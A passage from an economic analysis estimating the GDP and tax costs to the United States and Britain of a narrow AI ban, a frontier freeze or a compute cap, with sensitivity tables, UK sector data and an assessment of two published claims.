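| Federal tax on that output, year ten | 16 (1–220) | 89 (2–450) | 91 (2–450) |
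| Speculative: output in year ten if autonomous AI would have brought fast growth | Small if the regulator licenses agents | Up to 10,500 | Up to 10,500 |

In the middle case for a freeze, the first-year loss consists of $41 billion in investment output, $69 billion from lower household spending and $38 billion from lower productivity. The total is 0.5% of GDP. This is close to the IMF's estimate that a moderate correction in AI shares would reduce global growth by 0.4%. The loss equals about six weeks of growth at the unusually fast pace of the third quarter of 2026.

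More than half of the narrow ban's first-year cost comes from waiting for the regulator to review models. If each review takes twelve months, no new model reaches users in the first year, just as under a freeze. The government could avoid most of that cost by reviewing models before the law takes effect.

The freeze and the cap cost almost the same in year ten because Americans would be using Chinese models under both. If a freeze lasted only two years but the United States stayed two years behind, it would lose about $150 billion in year ten, compared with almost nothing if it caught up.

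The speculative line assumes growth of 4.6% a year without a ban and 2% with one, which leaves output 22% lower in year ten. This is an upper bound because it assumes no imported agents or ideas. At a probability of 10%, the expected loss is about $1 trillion, more than twice the middle estimate for a freeze. Adding the two would therefore give a total that depended mostly on the assumed 10% probability.

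Three inputs account for nearly all the uncertainty about a freeze in year ten. The table changes one of them at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input changed | Lower value | Loss | Higher value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years behind | 0.5 | $50 billion | 10 | $763 billion |
| AI's yearly productivity gain | 0.25 points | $219 billion | 1 point | $838 billion |
| Share of the gain that needs new models | 30% | $260 billion | 70% | $590 billion |

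Raising the share of investment lost from 10% to 50% changes the year-ten loss by only about $20 billion, but it raises the first-year loss from $123 billion to $190 billion. Household spending affects the first-year loss about as much. The loss is $114 billion if households cut spending by 1 cent for each dollar of share wealth they lose, and $182 billion if they cut it by 3 cents.

### What Britain has to lose

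The *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) from the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official budget forecaster, projects public-sector receipts of £1,316 billion in 2026–27, or 41.4% of GDP, which implies GDP of about £3.2 trillion. The British estimate still uses the earlier round figure of £3 trillion, so its productivity losses are about 6% too low in pounds.

The AI sector is a small part of the UK economy. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) counted more than 5,800 AI companies, with revenue of £23.9 billion and gross value added of £11.8 billion, or about 0.4% of GDP. Gross value added is the figure to compare with GDP because it subtracts the cost of bought-in goods and services from revenue. Revenue was only £10.6 billion in 2022, according to the Economics Observatory's *The rise of artificial intelligence*, so the sector is probably larger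 now.

Other headline figures don't measure lost output. MFAT's *Opportunities in the UK's fast growing AI market* (2025), from New Zealand's foreign ministry, values the British AI market at more than £72 billion, about six times the sector's value added. IT Brief UK's *UK tech sector valued at GBP £1.6 trillion, report finds* (2026) says that AI companies raised more than $11 billion of venture capital in the first half of 2026. This money will fund future spending, some of it abroad, and adding it to lost output would count some activity twice.

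Most of the sector does no frontier training. It employs more than 86,000 people, according to MFAT. The earlier estimate assumed that 2,000 people in Britain work on frontier models, most of them at Google DeepMind. At £400,000 each, their pay comes to £0.8 billion a year. Xinhua's *UK GDP up 0.7 pct in Q3* (2026) reports that computer programming grew at its fastest rate in three years, partly because of AI-linked businesses. Much of that growth could continue under a freeze if those businesses build products on existing or imported models.

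Companies' investment plans can be used to check the earlier estimate that a freeze would cost Britain £0.75–1.5 billion of output a year. In September 2025 Microsoft promised to spend $30 billion (£22 billion) in Britain by 2028, half of it on infrastructure. Google promised £5 billion over two years, including research at Google DeepMind. Microsoft's infrastructure spending and Google's investment come to roughly £5 billion a year. If a freeze stopped a quarter of that, and 40% of the stopped spending would have been domestic, Britain would lose £0.5 billion a year. The pay of the 1,200 frontier staff affected would add nearly £0.5 billion, bringing the total to about £1 billion. The two parts overlap slightly, and the total leaves out other companies' plans, but it falls within the earlier range.

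### British totals

The low and middle cases use the bottom and the midpoint of the earlier range for each ban. The high case applies the middle US estimates of the share of investment lost (5%, 25% and 40%) to the whole AI sector's value added. Researchers who change jobs replace 37.5% of the lost output in the first year, or half as much in the high case, and 62.5% by year ten. Emigration adds £0.02 billion, £0.1 billion or £0.17 billion a year to the cost, depending on the ban, and share prices do not change.

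British users keep buying new American models, so they lose no productivity in the first year. For year ten, the middle case includes a 10% chance that the United States permanently cuts Britain off and that, without a ban, British developers could have made up a fifth of the loss. In the high case this is certain, and AI is worth as much as in the high American case. The low case excludes this added cost. Under the narrow ban, the added cost is a tenth as large, because most British frontier work continues under licence.

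The tax rate is 40%, slightly above the 37.2% of GDP that the OBR expects taxes to equal this year, because researchers are highly paid.

| Yearly loss, £ billion | Narrow ban | Frontier freeze | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, first year | 0.2 (0.1–0.5) | 0.8 (0.6–2.5) | 1.3 (0.9–4.0) |
| Tax, first year | 0.1 (0–0.2) | 0.3 (0.2–1.0) | 0.5 (0.4–1.6) |
| Output, year ten | 0.3 (0.1–4.4) | 2.0 (0.4–43) | 2.3 (0.6–44) |
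| Tax, year ten | 0.1 (0–1.8) | 0.8 (0.2–17) | 0.9 (0.2–18) |
| Speculative: output in year ten if autonomous AI would have brought fast growth | Near zero if Britain can import agents | Near zero if Britain can import agents; otherwise about 600 | Same as freeze |

The first-year cost of a British freeze would be about 0.03% of GDP. That is too small to detect in the national accounts, because the Office for National Statistics typically revises its first estimate of quarterly growth by 0.27 percentage points within three years, according to its *GDP first quarterly estimate, UK* (2026).

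The British estimate depends most on whether imports are allowed. If Britain also banned foreign models better than its own, the middle estimate for a freeze in year ten would rise from £2 billion to about £76 billion. The second most important input is AI's yearly contribution to productivity. The OBR expects AI to add only 0.2 points a year by the medium term, partly because adoption is still limited. In September 2026, 30% of British businesses used some kind of AI, up from 15% two years earlier. Using 0.2 points instead of 0.5 would lower the cost with imports banned to about £31 billion.

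The OBR calculated that productivity growth 0.5 percentage points a year below its forecast would add about £40 billion to government borrowing by 2030–31. If Britain also banned AI imports, a freeze would lower growth by 0.25 points in the middle case, which implies that it could add about £20 billion. With the OBR's smaller estimate of AI's contribution, the figure would be about £8 billion. The cost to the Treasury would be smaller if AI would otherwise have moved income from wages to profits, a risk that the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) mentions.

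An American freeze could hurt British public finances more than a British one. The OBR forecasts that if share prices were about 10% lower, annual receipts would be £12 billion lower in 2031–32. If an American freeze lowered British share prices by 3%, the Treasury would lose about £3.6 billion a year by then, compared with £0.3 billion in the first year of a British freeze.

### Questions for judging another estimate

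1. Which ban does the estimate cover? In year ten, the middle American loss is $78 billion under a narrow ban and $425 billion under a freeze.
2. Which country bears the loss, and does the estimate measure GDP or national income? The difference matters for Britain because Google DeepMind has a foreign owner.
3. Is the figure gross or net? An American freeze stops $150 billion of investment a year. That is $60 billion of output after subtracting imports, and $41 billion after counting what freed workers and capital produce in the first year.
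4. Does it cover one year or many? A present value over 20 years should not be compared with one year's GDP unless the estimate says so.
5. Can people still buy frontier AI from abroad? For Britain, this changes the cost of a freeze almost fortyfold.
6. Does the country stop alone or with others? If every country froze development, nobody could import better models. The middle American loss in year ten would rise from $425 billion to $763 billion, and the British one from £2 billion to about £76 billion. A joint freeze would reduce the danger more, but it would cost users more too.

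### Two published claims

In Sytsma's simulations for RAND, having only tool AI would cost the United States $36–84 trillion. Spread evenly over 20 years at Sytsma's discount rate of 8%, that is $3.7–8.6 trillion a year, roughly 9 to 20 times the middle estimate for a freeze in year ten.

Much of the difference comes from the policy, since all three bans leave today's agents legal and Sytsma's tool-AI economy has no agents. The figure is also of little use for estimating Britain's cost, because the model leaves out imports. The figure belongs on the speculative line, multiplied by the probability that autonomous AI would bring such growth.

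Leahy and Alfour claim the opposite, that a ban on superintelligence alone would do a country little economic harm, but they do not say how long the ban would last or whether it would cover imports. The claim holds up well for Britain. If imports stay legal, even the high case costs £4.4 billion in year ten, about 0.15% of GDP.

For the United States, whether the cost is small depends on how the regulator conducts its reviews. The middle estimate of $78 billion in year ten is about 0.3% of GDP, which is small for a policy meant to prevent a catastrophe. But if each review took a year and companies could not train the next model in the meantime, with the other inputs unchanged, the loss would be about $378 billion, nearly as much as under a freeze.
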